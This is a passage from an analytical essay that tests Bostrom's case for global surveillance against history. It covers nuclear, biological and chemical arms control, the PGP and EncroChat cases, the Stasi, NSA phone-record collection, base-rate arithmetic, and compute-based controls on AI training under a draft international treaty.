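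That partial enforcement has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. When Bostrom wrote in 2019, no private group was believed to have ever possessed a nuclear weapon, and no case has come to light since.

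Physics explains much of this. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and separating it takes specialised equipment that few companies make. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a first bomb. Even a plant that wasted nothing would need about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium to obtain that much. The alternative, plutonium, requires a reactor and a plant for handling intensely radioactive fuel.

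Institutions have added to these obstacles. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. After India's first test in 1974, the main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states had tested a bomb before the treaty, three never joined it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test.

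It is hard to say how much the treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons, because some countries that could have built a bomb relied on an American promise of protection instead, and others decided that a bomb was not worth building. The main barrier for terrorists is physical, since they would have to steal the material or persuade a state to supply it. Police have seized stolen weapons-grade uranium several times since the early 1990s, but in amounts too small for a bomb.

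These controls limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons much more than the number of weapons. The American and Soviet stockpiles grew until the world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Bostrom sees the failure to disarm as a sign of what happens when no global authority can enforce a compromise.

### Three secret nuclear programmes

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared nuclear material. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret enrichment programme that ran for about ten years, partly at a site that inspectors were visiting. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors with the right to go anywhere, and they uncovered the programme with the help of a defector.

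Iraq's case supports the consultants' 1946 warning that inspectors would struggle to police a bomb programme alongside a lawful nuclear industry. It also casts doubt on their belief that nobody could hide such a large effort, although they had assumed that the Authority would control all the uranium.

The inspectors who entered Iraq in 1991 had powers closer to those of a world government than any earlier inspectors had. Iraq still denied having an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995, and inspectors found it very difficult to prove that nothing was left. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had. An authority policing AI could make the same mistake, since a missing model is even harder to account for than a missing warhead.

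South Africa built six nuclear bombs using its own uranium. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and diplomatic pressure prevented a test, but the programme continued for about 12 more years. South Africa did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1991, so the IAEA had no right to inspect its weapons work. President F. W. de Klerk closed the programme, and his government dismantled the bombs before he revealed them to parliament in 1993.

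In the third case, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole designs for enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme. From about 1987 his network sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, drawing on suppliers in several countries. American and British intelligence eventually penetrated the network. In October 2003 the authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which soon gave up its programme. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

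The Iraqi programme lasted about 10 years, and the other two about 15 each. Routine inspection exposed none of them. Governments learned of them through war, satellites, spies, defectors and confessions. A world government could have inspected South Africa without its consent and put Khan on trial, but it would still have needed information about where to look.

### A biological ban without inspectors

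The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty and then expanded its own programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, estimated that about 60,000 people worked on Soviet biological weapons at the programme's height. The programme continued until the early 1990s.

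The convention did not provide for inspectors. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outside experts argued for years about whether to believe it.

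Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed. Thousands of people must have known what they were working on. Their long silence is a reason not to rely on whistleblowers in a police state, especially to expose a secret AI laboratory, which would need far fewer staff.

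Inspectors might have made the Soviet biological weapons programme more costly and harder to expand, but they might not have exposed it. The same fermenters can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and microbes multiply, so a small missing sample matters as much as a large one. States later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

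Chemical weapons fall between the nuclear and biological cases. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 has its own inspectorate, which has overseen the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Yet in 2017 international investigators concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin, a nerve agent, on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. The investigators had no power to make the Security Council act on their findings.

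### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a private group trying to acquire weapons of mass destruction. It had roughly 10,000 members in Japan, many more in Russia, and assets estimated at several hundred million dollars or more. Its members included trained scientists. It bought a sheep station in Australia and looked for uranium there, but never came close to building a nuclear weapon.

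The cult's biological programme also failed. Between 1990 and 1995 it repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, without causing any known deaths. The anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 was a strain used in animal vaccines. The attacks failed because the cult's biologists were not good enough and its leaders demanded quick results, not because any inspector or treaty stopped them.

Aum Shinrikyo had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people at the time, and in March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway. It had built a plant to produce sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked properly. The sarin used in the subway was impure, made in a hurry and badly dispersed, so the attack killed far fewer people than it might have.

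The police had plenty of warning. In 1989, cult members had murdered a lawyer who opposed them, along with his wife and baby son. After the Matsumoto attack in 1994, investigators focused on an innocent man whose wife was among the victims. Later that year, people living near the cult's compound complained of fumes, and police found traces of sarin by-products in the soil. The police planned a raid for 22 March 1995, but the cult was expecting it and attacked on 20 March.

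A world government would not obviously have done better. Japan's police had legal authority over the cult, but several regional forces held different pieces of the evidence, and officials were wary of confronting a registered religion. Japan also had no law specifically against making sarin until after the subway attack. A single national investigation and a better law might have been enough to prevent the attack.

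Aum Shinrikyo is weak support for the view that private groups will always be too incompetent to cause a catastrophe, because its chemists learned from their mistakes and killed more people in the second attack than in the first. AI could weaken the protection that incompetence provides, though the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the models of 2025 gave novices little of the skill that the cult's biologists lacked.

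### Conditions for control and how AI compares

Control worked best where a weapon required a scarce input, production needed a large and visible site, few suppliers sold the equipment, and inspectors could go beyond the sites a government had declared. Nuclear weapons come closest to meeting all four conditions, and biological weapons meet hardly any. Training a new frontier AI model resembles the nuclear case, while running a copy of an old model resembles the biological one.

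| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Training a frontier model | Running a copied model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Yes, bomb-grade uranium or plutonium | Partly, since many ingredients have ordinary uses | No, microbes multiply | Yes, thousands of advanced chips | No, a file and suitable hardware |
| Large, visible site | Usually, though Iraq hid one programme | Sometimes, but it can look like a pesticide plant | No, it can look like a vaccine plant | Yes, at present | No |
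| Few suppliers | Yes, though Khan found others | No | No | Yes, for chips | No, anyone with a copy can share it |
| Intrusive inspection | In many states, by agreement | Mainly at declared sites | None under the treaty | No international system | Would mean searching private computers |

Advanced chips are to AI training what uranium and plutonium are to nuclear bombs, but chips have many more lawful uses. In 1946 nuclear technology had little economic value and was used in only a few places, so the Authority would have taken over a small industry. An AI authority that owned every large data centre would control machines that banks, hospitals and millions of other customers depend on.

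The consultants' best idea might still apply to part of that industry. Allowing very large training runs only at licensed sites would be easier to enforce than banning training for harmful purposes, because inspectors would not have to work out the developer's intent. This rule would do nothing about copied models, since using one to commit a crime may look exactly like using it for homework.

Zaidi and Dafoe set out several other weaknesses in the comparison. Governments controlled the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. A nuclear test is also easier for other countries to detect than progress in AI. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, extra warheads add little to its security, but no similar limit is visible for AI. A state that agreed to stop at a certain level of AI would therefore give up more than one that agreed to cap its number of warheads.

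They also argue that the great powers of 2021 had less sharply opposed interests than the superpowers of 1946. That argument looks less convincing after the chip disputes of 2026. Their point about public fear still holds. People had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki before diplomats discussed how to control it, and misuse of AI has so far produced nothing comparable.

One of the bodies Ho and colleagues outline is a public-private partnership that would develop advanced AI or give poorer countries access to it. Like the Atomic Development Authority planned in 1946, which was to supply reactor fuel, it would give states an incentive to join. But they acknowledge that AI's mixture of civilian and dangerous uses might limit what such a body could safely share. They also expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult, and think that agreements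 covering smaller rivalries may be more feasible.

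## What encryption and mass surveillance show about watching whole populations

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a few large sites, but a copied AI model may be running in any house with a good enough computer. To find it, an authority might have to watch everybody. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict the spread of encryption software, which people could also copy at home, and intelligence agencies in several countries have monitored whole populations to find a few people.

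### The program nobody could recall

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. His lawyer, Philip Dubois, explained in his correspondence that US law treated encryption software as a munition and anyone who exported it without a licence could go to prison.

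PGP soon turned up abroad, and the US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years. In November 1994, officers stopped him at an airport near Washington on his way home from a speaking tour and questioned him without his lawyer, according to a court declaration available from EFF, a digital-rights group. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reported that Zimmermann denied putting the program on the internet. Dubois told the press that his client had given it to friends as a political statement and wanted them to pass it around, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

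To convict Zimmermann, prosecutors would probably have had to persuade a court, for the first time, that posting software on the internet counted as exporting it. In 1995 he weakened their case by having MIT Press publish PGP's source code as a book and applying for a licence to export it. If the government allowed the export, it would struggle to explain why sending the same text electronically was a crime. If it refused, BRG's *Pretty, Pretty, Pretty Good Privacy* argues, it would almost certainly lose in court and endanger its other controls on encryption. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anybody.

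By then, convicting Zimmermann would have punished him without retrieving any copies of PGP. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* called the law unenforceable because the technology was already circulating worldwide. Every copy of a program works as well as the original, and its owner can make more. Suppose 100,000 people had PGP and the police deleted 99.99 per cent of the copies. If the remaining 10 doubled every week, they would exceed 100,000 again within 14 weeks. To stop the spread, even a world government would have to find nearly every copy at about the same time.

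PGP also didn't depend on an organisation that the authorities could close. It became the world's most widely used email encryption software without funding, paid staff or a company behind it, according to Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Phil Zimmermann* (2002).

The export rules had more effect on companies than on activists. Netscape, for example, offered Americans a web browser with strong encryption and foreigners a deliberately weakened version. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, so the rules made ordinary users abroad less secure for several years. The damage lasted until at least 2015, when researchers discovered that many websites still supported the weakened encryption and that attackers could exploit it against modern browsers.

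### From the Clipper chip to phone backups

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had designed the Clipper chip to encrypt phone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves. The scheme was voluntary, so criminals could buy other encryption products. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could also block police access while keeping the encryption. Hardly anyone bought the devices, and the plan had failed by 1996.

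Later that year the administration stopped treating most commercial encryption as a munition. In January 2000 it let companies sell most encryption products abroad after a single government review. It relaxed the rules partly because people were evading them, but also because American companies complained of losing sales to foreign competitors and some judges had begun to treat source code as constitutionally protected speech. A world government would have no foreign competitors to worry about, so it could probably keep such rules for longer.

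The argument returned once phones offered end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging companies to scan for images of child sexual abuse. A company cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages, so it would have to scan them on the user's phone before encryption. Supporters cited the harm to the children in the images, while critics objected to inspecting the private messages of people who were not suspected of anything. In November 2025 EU governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning, which they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

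According to press reports, Britain secretly ordered Apple in January 2025 to provide access to encrypted backups belonging to users anywhere in the world. Apple responded in February by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British customers. In August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had dropped the demand, but by October newspapers were reporting a new order limited to British users.

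A single order to a company can therefore change the protection of millions of people within weeks, which no government managed to do with PGP. But such an order mostly affects people who rely on the company's default settings. Determined actors can use independent software, as Zimmermann's friends did.

### Police inside the criminals' phones

Criminals still have to get their software and phones from somebody. EncroChat sold encrypted phones for about €1,000, plus €1,500 for each six months of service. French police began investigating the company in 2017 because they kept finding its phones in operations against gangs. They discovered that the company used servers in France, and eventually installed a device that got round the encryption (Eurojust, *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests*, 2023). Reuters reported that police had been reading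 messages for months when the network shut down in June 2020.

By June 2023 the EncroChat messages had led to 6,558 arrests, including 197 of people the police classed as high-value targets. Courts had imposed 7,134 years in prison. The authorities had seized or frozen nearly €900 million and confiscated more than 100 tonnes of cocaine.

The American Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) went further and helped build a network of its own. ANOM, a messaging service for criminals, launched in October 2019 and became more popular after police closed a rival, according to Corder, Perry and Spagat. The authorities received a copy of every message, collecting 27 million in 45 languages from some 12,000 devices over about 18 months. By the time they revealed the operation in June 2021, they had made more than 800 arrests in 16 countries (ExecutiveGov's *Messaging Platform Helps FBI Catch Transnational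 Criminal Networks; Randy Grossman Quoted*). GBH's *Drug Rings' Favorite New Encrypted Platform Had One Flaw* (2021) reported that they had also identified over 300 criminal groups and seized more than eight tons of cocaine.

These operations are good evidence that police can reach criminals who use encryption. The criminals trusted a supplier, and the police either broke into the supplier's system or ran the service themselves. A business that rented forbidden AI models to criminals would have the same weakness, but a model running on its owner's computer would not, because there would be no supplier's server to break into.

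Most users nevertheless escaped arrest, at least at first. EncroChat had an estimated 60,000 users, so even if everyone arrested was a user, the police had caught only 11 per cent of them after three years. By the day of the announcement, police had made about 7 arrests for every 100 ANOM devices. These are excellent results against the drug trade, since each arrest prevents some crime, but they fall far short of the near-perfect prevention that Bostrom's argument requires.

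Criminals can also learn from the arrests. In Security Magazine's *US and Australian law enforcement hack into app*, the security researcher Christoph Hebeisen observed that closing one service usually sends its users to another. He thought they might move to ordinary encrypted apps and hide among innocent people. The police would then lose much of their advantage, since an FBI agent said every ANOM device had furthered criminal activity, whereas only a tiny share of the phones running a popular messaging app do.

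### East Germany's informers

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, watched East Germany more closely than almost any other police force has watched a country. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial informers, or roughly one staff member for every 180 of the country's 16.4 million people and one informer for every 87. Some historians think the number of informers is too high. Stasi officers opened letters, tapped telephones and recruited people to report on their colleagues and sometimes their own families. The Stasi left about 111 kilometres of files.

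The Stasi still failed to prevent several things East Germany's leaders feared. In June 1953, when it was three years old and much smaller than it later became, it did not foresee an uprising that Soviet tanks had to put down. About 2.7 million people left the country before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. In 1979 Werner Stiller, an officer in the Stasi's foreign intelligence service, fled to the West with secret documents.

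In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not intervene. The Berlin Wall opened a month later, and in January 1990 a crowd occupied the Stasi's headquarters. The Stasi had many informers in the opposition groups and had warned the leadership about public discontent, but the protesters had become too numerous to arrest.

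East Germany is a poor test of whether a force like the Stasi could stop a lone attacker. The Leipzig marchers wanted to be seen, unlike a terrorist, who wants to stay hidden. Few East Germans tried to commit mass murder, and the Stasi's files cannot show how many it deterred. But the Stasi's staff and informer numbers show how much labour close surveillance took before computers could help. At East German ratios, a world of 8 billion people would need about 44 million officers and 92 million informers.

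### The records of nearly every American phone call

Computers let the United States collect information about nearly everyone with a much smaller staff. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA began collecting records of nearly all calls from certain American phone companies. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not the conversation. From 2006 the agency collected them under orders from a secret court. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013.

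Before an NSA analyst could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to decide that there was reasonable suspicion of a link to terrorism. The analyst could then see everyone within three "hops" of that number: its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had been in touch with 100 others, with no overlap, a single search would have covered 1,010,100 numbers. Stopping after two hops would have cut that to 10,100. From 2012 the NSA also ran such searches automatically and stored the results together, according to *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the testimony of the chairman of the board that reviewed the programme.

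The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent federal agency that saw classified evidence, concluded that the programme had "shown minimal value in safeguarding the nation from terrorism". It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation, and none in which they had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. A review group appointed by President Barack Obama had reached a similar conclusion the month before.

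Intelligence agencies had offered 12 success stories. In seven of them, the records added or confirmed details about suspects or plots that investigators already knew about. In five, they helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection. In four urgent cases, the NSA passed on phone numbers quickly, but none of these leads helped stop an attack. Some cases fell into more than one group.

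Only one case led to someone the FBI was not already investigating. In 2007 the NSA linked a Somali number it was tracking to the San Diego phone of Basaaly Moalin, who had sent money to the militant group al-Shabaab but was not planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him some years earlier, and his number was already connected to other open cases. The board also doubted that the NSA needed everyone's records to find him, since the NSA had started from a specific number.

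The most famous success story was the foiling of a plan to bomb the New York subway. In September 2009 the NSA was monitoring the email of a known al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to him urgently about explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. Zazi learned that he was being watched, gave up the plan and flew home, where agents arrested him a week later. Investigators found Zazi by monitoring the courier, and the phone records' only concrete contribution was a new number for an accomplice whom the FBI had already identified.

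Two of the board's five members defended the programme. Rachel Brand weighed its potential benefit against what she saw as a small intrusion on privacy, since nobody looked at most of the records. She argued that its value might become clear only during another large plot, when analysts would need years of records at once. Robert Mueller, a former FBI director, had testified that the programme could have provided an opportunity to prevent the 2001 attacks. Elisebeth Collins Cook thought the board had undervalued information that let investigators rule people out, but she agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as designed, justified its potential risks to privacy.

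Brand had a fair point about the short record. Even a programme that stopped an average of one attack per decade would have about a 50 per cent chance of stopping none in seven years. But this shows only that the programme might have been useful. Investigators can request a particular suspect's phone records without storing everyone else's, and this might have given them the same opportunity in 2001.

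In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could ask them for the contacts of approved targets and those contacts' own contacts. In 2018 the agency still received more than 434 million records, some of them duplicates, by targeting just 11 people, according to FCW. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2020 that the records covered more than 19 million phone numbers, or over 1.7 million per target. It counted only 15 intelligence reports from the new system, and the FBI had received unique information from it just twice. The system produced so little partly because many people had moved from phone calls to messaging apps.

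The board was much more positive about Section 702, a separate programme that targets foreigners abroad and collects the content of their messages. E Pluribus Unum's *PCLOB issues report on U.S. government surveillance under Section 702 of FISA* says the board considered it a strong and effective tool against terrorism. The programme also collects many bystanders' messages, but each search for information begins with a chosen target.

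### Eight million false alarms

Searching a whole population tends to flag far more innocent people than plotters, because nearly everyone is innocent, and better equipment only partly solves this. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotters, the low end of Bostrom's guess, and a detector flags 99 per cent of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people, or about 8 million.

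The detector would find 7,920 plotters and miss 80. It would also flag 0.1 per cent of the other 7,999,992,000 people, or about 8 million, which is roughly 1,000 false alarms for every plotter it found. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because this ratio depends so heavily on how rare plotters are.

The authority could check the 8 million people again with a different method before arresting anyone. Suppose each further check correctly flags 95 per cent of the remaining plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the remaining innocent people.

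| After | Plotters flagged | Plotters missed so far | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 7,920 | 80 | about 8,000,000 | 1,010 |
| Second check | 7,524 | 476 | about 80,000 | 11 |
| Third check | 7,148 | 852 | about 800 | 0.1 |

The second check removes 99 per cent of the false alarms, and after the third check nearly nine out of ten remaining suspects are guilty. But each check also clears some real plotters, and by the end the authority has missed 852 of them, more than ten times as many as the first detector missed. It could keep watching the people it had cleared, but it would then still be monitoring millions who had done nothing wrong.

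The table assumes that the checks' errors are independent. In practice, several checks may wrongly flag the same people. Suppose 1 per cent of the first 8 million false alarms, or 80,000 people, are vaccine researchers and others whose lawful work looks just like preparation for an attack. If every automatic check flags them, automatic checks alone can never reduce the list below 80,000 innocent people. Only a human investigation that establishes what they are doing can clear them.

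The number of investigators needed also depends on how often the authority screens people. If one investigator can check one person a day and works 220 days a year, about 36,000 investigators would need a year to clear 8 million people once. If the detector screened everyone daily and made new mistakes at the same rate, it would produce 8 million false alarms a day, or almost 3 billion a year. The authority would need at least 8 million investigators on duty each day.

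Bostrom suggests that after nuclear attacks on a few great cities, a frightened public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He also mentions locking up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack, which is almost the same ratio. The first detector here would flag ten times as many innocent people per plotter as that standard allows. To meet it in one step, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one innocent person in 10,000. If the authority caught all 8,000 plotters at Bostrom's ratio, it would jail 800,000 innocent people.

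Searching a smaller group is a much easier way to improve the results. Suppose a million people work with dangerous pathogens or buy the equipment to do so, and 100 of them are plotters. The same detector would find 99 plotters and raise about 1,000 false alarms, or about ten for each plotter found instead of a thousand. It would miss any plotter outside the group, so this approach works only while the dangerous technology requires unusual skills or materials. ANOM's users were an extreme example of a small group, because there was good reason to suspect practically all of them.

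### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would reduce such errors by collecting far more information about everybody. The original panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could look into any cell. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby.

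If the AI detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a human "freedom officer". The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Both people and machines check the officers' conduct.

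Such a system would make the long dispute over encryption largely irrelevant. Encryption protects a message on its way between two devices, but the sender and recipient have to be able to read it. The authorities could therefore see what people typed and what appeared on their screens without breaking any codes. The French police exploited a similar weakness in EncroChat when they got round its encryption without breaking it. Bostrom accepts that encryption makes the future of online surveillance hard to predict, but he expects strong surveillance of the physical world to carry over into the digital one.

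Bostrom writes that if the yearly cost fell to about $140 a person, the whole world could be under constant surveillance for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether that is right depends on whether GDP is converted to dollars at market exchange rates or adjusted for purchasing power. The adjustment reflects that a dollar buys more in poor countries, so it makes the world economy look larger and the cost a smaller share of it.

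| Year and measure | World GDP | Cost at $140 a person | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, market exchange rates | about $88 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 1.2 per cent |
| 2019, purchasing power | about $136 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 0.8 per cent |
| 2025, market exchange rates | about $117 trillion | $1.15 trillion | just under 1 per cent |
| 2025, purchasing power | about $206 trillion | $1.15 trillion | 0.6 per cent |

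When Bostrom published the claim in 2019, it was correct only in terms of purchasing power. By 2025 it was also correct at market exchange rates, but partly because of inflation. If the $140 had risen with American consumer prices, it would have been about $175, and the cost would again have been about 1.2 per cent at market rates. Market rates are the better guide to the cost of cameras and chips, which sell for similar prices everywhere, while purchasing power is a better guide to the local wages of freedom officers. By either measure, a world government that expected a catastrophe could afford the system, since many countries spend 2 per cent of GDP or more on their armed forces.

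The $140 may not be enough to pay for the system. In 2025 Google charged 10 cents per million tokens, the small units in which AI models process data, for input to one of its cheapest models. One low-resolution image takes 66 tokens, so analysing an image every second, all day, would cost about 57 cents a day, or $208 a year. That excludes the cost of the sound, the tag, the data connection and the officers. A very large customer would pay less, and prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly, so $140 could become realistic. But a cheap model analysing one low-resolution image a second might miss much of what matters.

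Even at $208, AI would cost far less than human labour. Watching one person around the clock takes about four full-time workers. If each earned $10,000 a year, that would cost $40,000, nearly 200 times as much as the AI. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies after their users asked ChatGPT to help plan tools for monitoring social media. This shows interest in such systems, but not how well they work or how many staff they replace.

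The number of human officers needed would depend mainly on how many false alarms the AI raised. If it referred one person in 1,000 to an officer each day, and each referral took ten minutes, the 8 million daily referrals would occupy about 167,000 officers working eight-hour days, or about 280,000 allowing for weekends and holidays. East Germany had about that many Stasi officers and informers for a population one five-hundredth the size of the world's. If the AI referred everybody once a day, the system would need around 280 million officers.

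Bostrom expects the system, if it works as advertised, to save money overall because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. The American phone-records programme is a reason for caution, since officials presented it as a success for months before the board examined their examples.

Constant video would reveal far more than phone records did. For example, a camera could record someone preparing a weapon. Video would be less useful against someone misusing AI, who might type a short, harmless-looking instruction and leave the computer to work for days with its screen off. The camera would then record only the person's ordinary activities, so the authority would also have to monitor the computer.

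## Controlling AI through its chips and data centres

An authority could begin by monitoring the data centres where companies train frontier models, rather than the billions of computers in homes and offices, because a good home computer would need thousands of years to train one of these models.

Sastry and colleagues think compute is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, for four reasons. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Compute is excludable, meaning a supplier can keep chips from a particular customer. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and the operations they perform. Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain, so a government has few factories to watch.

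These properties can help a government find out who is developing powerful AI, steer chips towards useful projects, and enforce rules against dangerous ones. But Sastry and colleagues do not think controlling compute is enough, because some small, specialised models could also be dangerous. They would still leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy, so this kind of control would not reach someone running a copied model at home.

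### From the chip factory to the inspector

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty under which AI chips would be tracked from manufacture to disposal. The treaty's main aim is to stop anybody from building a superintelligence that humans could not control, but Scher and colleagues expect it to reduce misuse as well. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate the controls. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses.

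The controls would start in the chip factories. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The technical body would track each new AI chip until its buyer installed it in a declared data centre, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China is developing its own supply chain, which would give inspectors more factories to watch.

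Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers chips that companies have already sold much harder to track than new ones, especially if smugglers moved them without leaving records. Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to put its larger clusters, or groups of connected chips, into declared facilities. It would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving a chip. A broken chip would stay on the register until the technical body had certified its destruction.

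Private owners could keep their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they were. The treaty measures clusters against the H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. It measures training by the number of operations, simple calculations such as multiplying two numbers. 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

| Limit | Level | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | 16 H100s or the equivalent | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |
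| Monitored training | 10^22 operations | The developer needs approval and inspectors may watch |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Any training | 10^24 operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |

The ban would cover models that are already ordinary, such as DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because the same number of operations produces better models every year.

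A developer training a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would first have to hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They would accept only methods from an approved list, and the technical body could pause the training if the model showed worrying abilities.

People could still use existing models, so inspectors would have to tell training from inference. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data during training than during inference. Slow cables between chips could therefore allow inference while making large-scale training impractical. If inspectors could not work out what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

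The 16-chip limit is better at preventing people from training new models than from modifying existing ones. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running efficiently at low numerical precision, would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. On the same assumptions, the chips would reach 10^23 in about 73 days. A small group with about $500,000 of hardware could therefore break the rule on modifying existing models without owning enough chips to attract inspectors.

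If a country suspected another of cheating, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the coalition's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. As drafted, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Baruch tried to abolish this kind of veto in 1946. The treaty partly makes up for the veto by letting both countries gather intelligence on each other and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

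National agencies would punish researchers and companies that broke the rules. A state that broke them would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then possibly action to disrupt its project. Like the penalties in Baruch's plan, these measures would probably have little effect on a great power unless other states were willing to go to war.

### What a training run requires

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at the treaty's standard precision. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a large cluster might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second and take about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations.

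Each chip draws up to 700 watts. The last column of the table adds an assumed 700 watts per chip for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling.

| H100-class chips | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Power for the chips alone | Power for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 70 megawatts | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 7 megawatts | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 10 months | 700 kilowatts | 1.4 megawatts |
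| 100 | 8 years | 70 kilowatts | 140 kilowatts |

The site with 100 chips would use about as much electricity as 120 American homes. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. That is nearly 70 times the power of the site with 10,000 chips. A government could easily overlook the site with 100 chips, but hardly Colossus 2.

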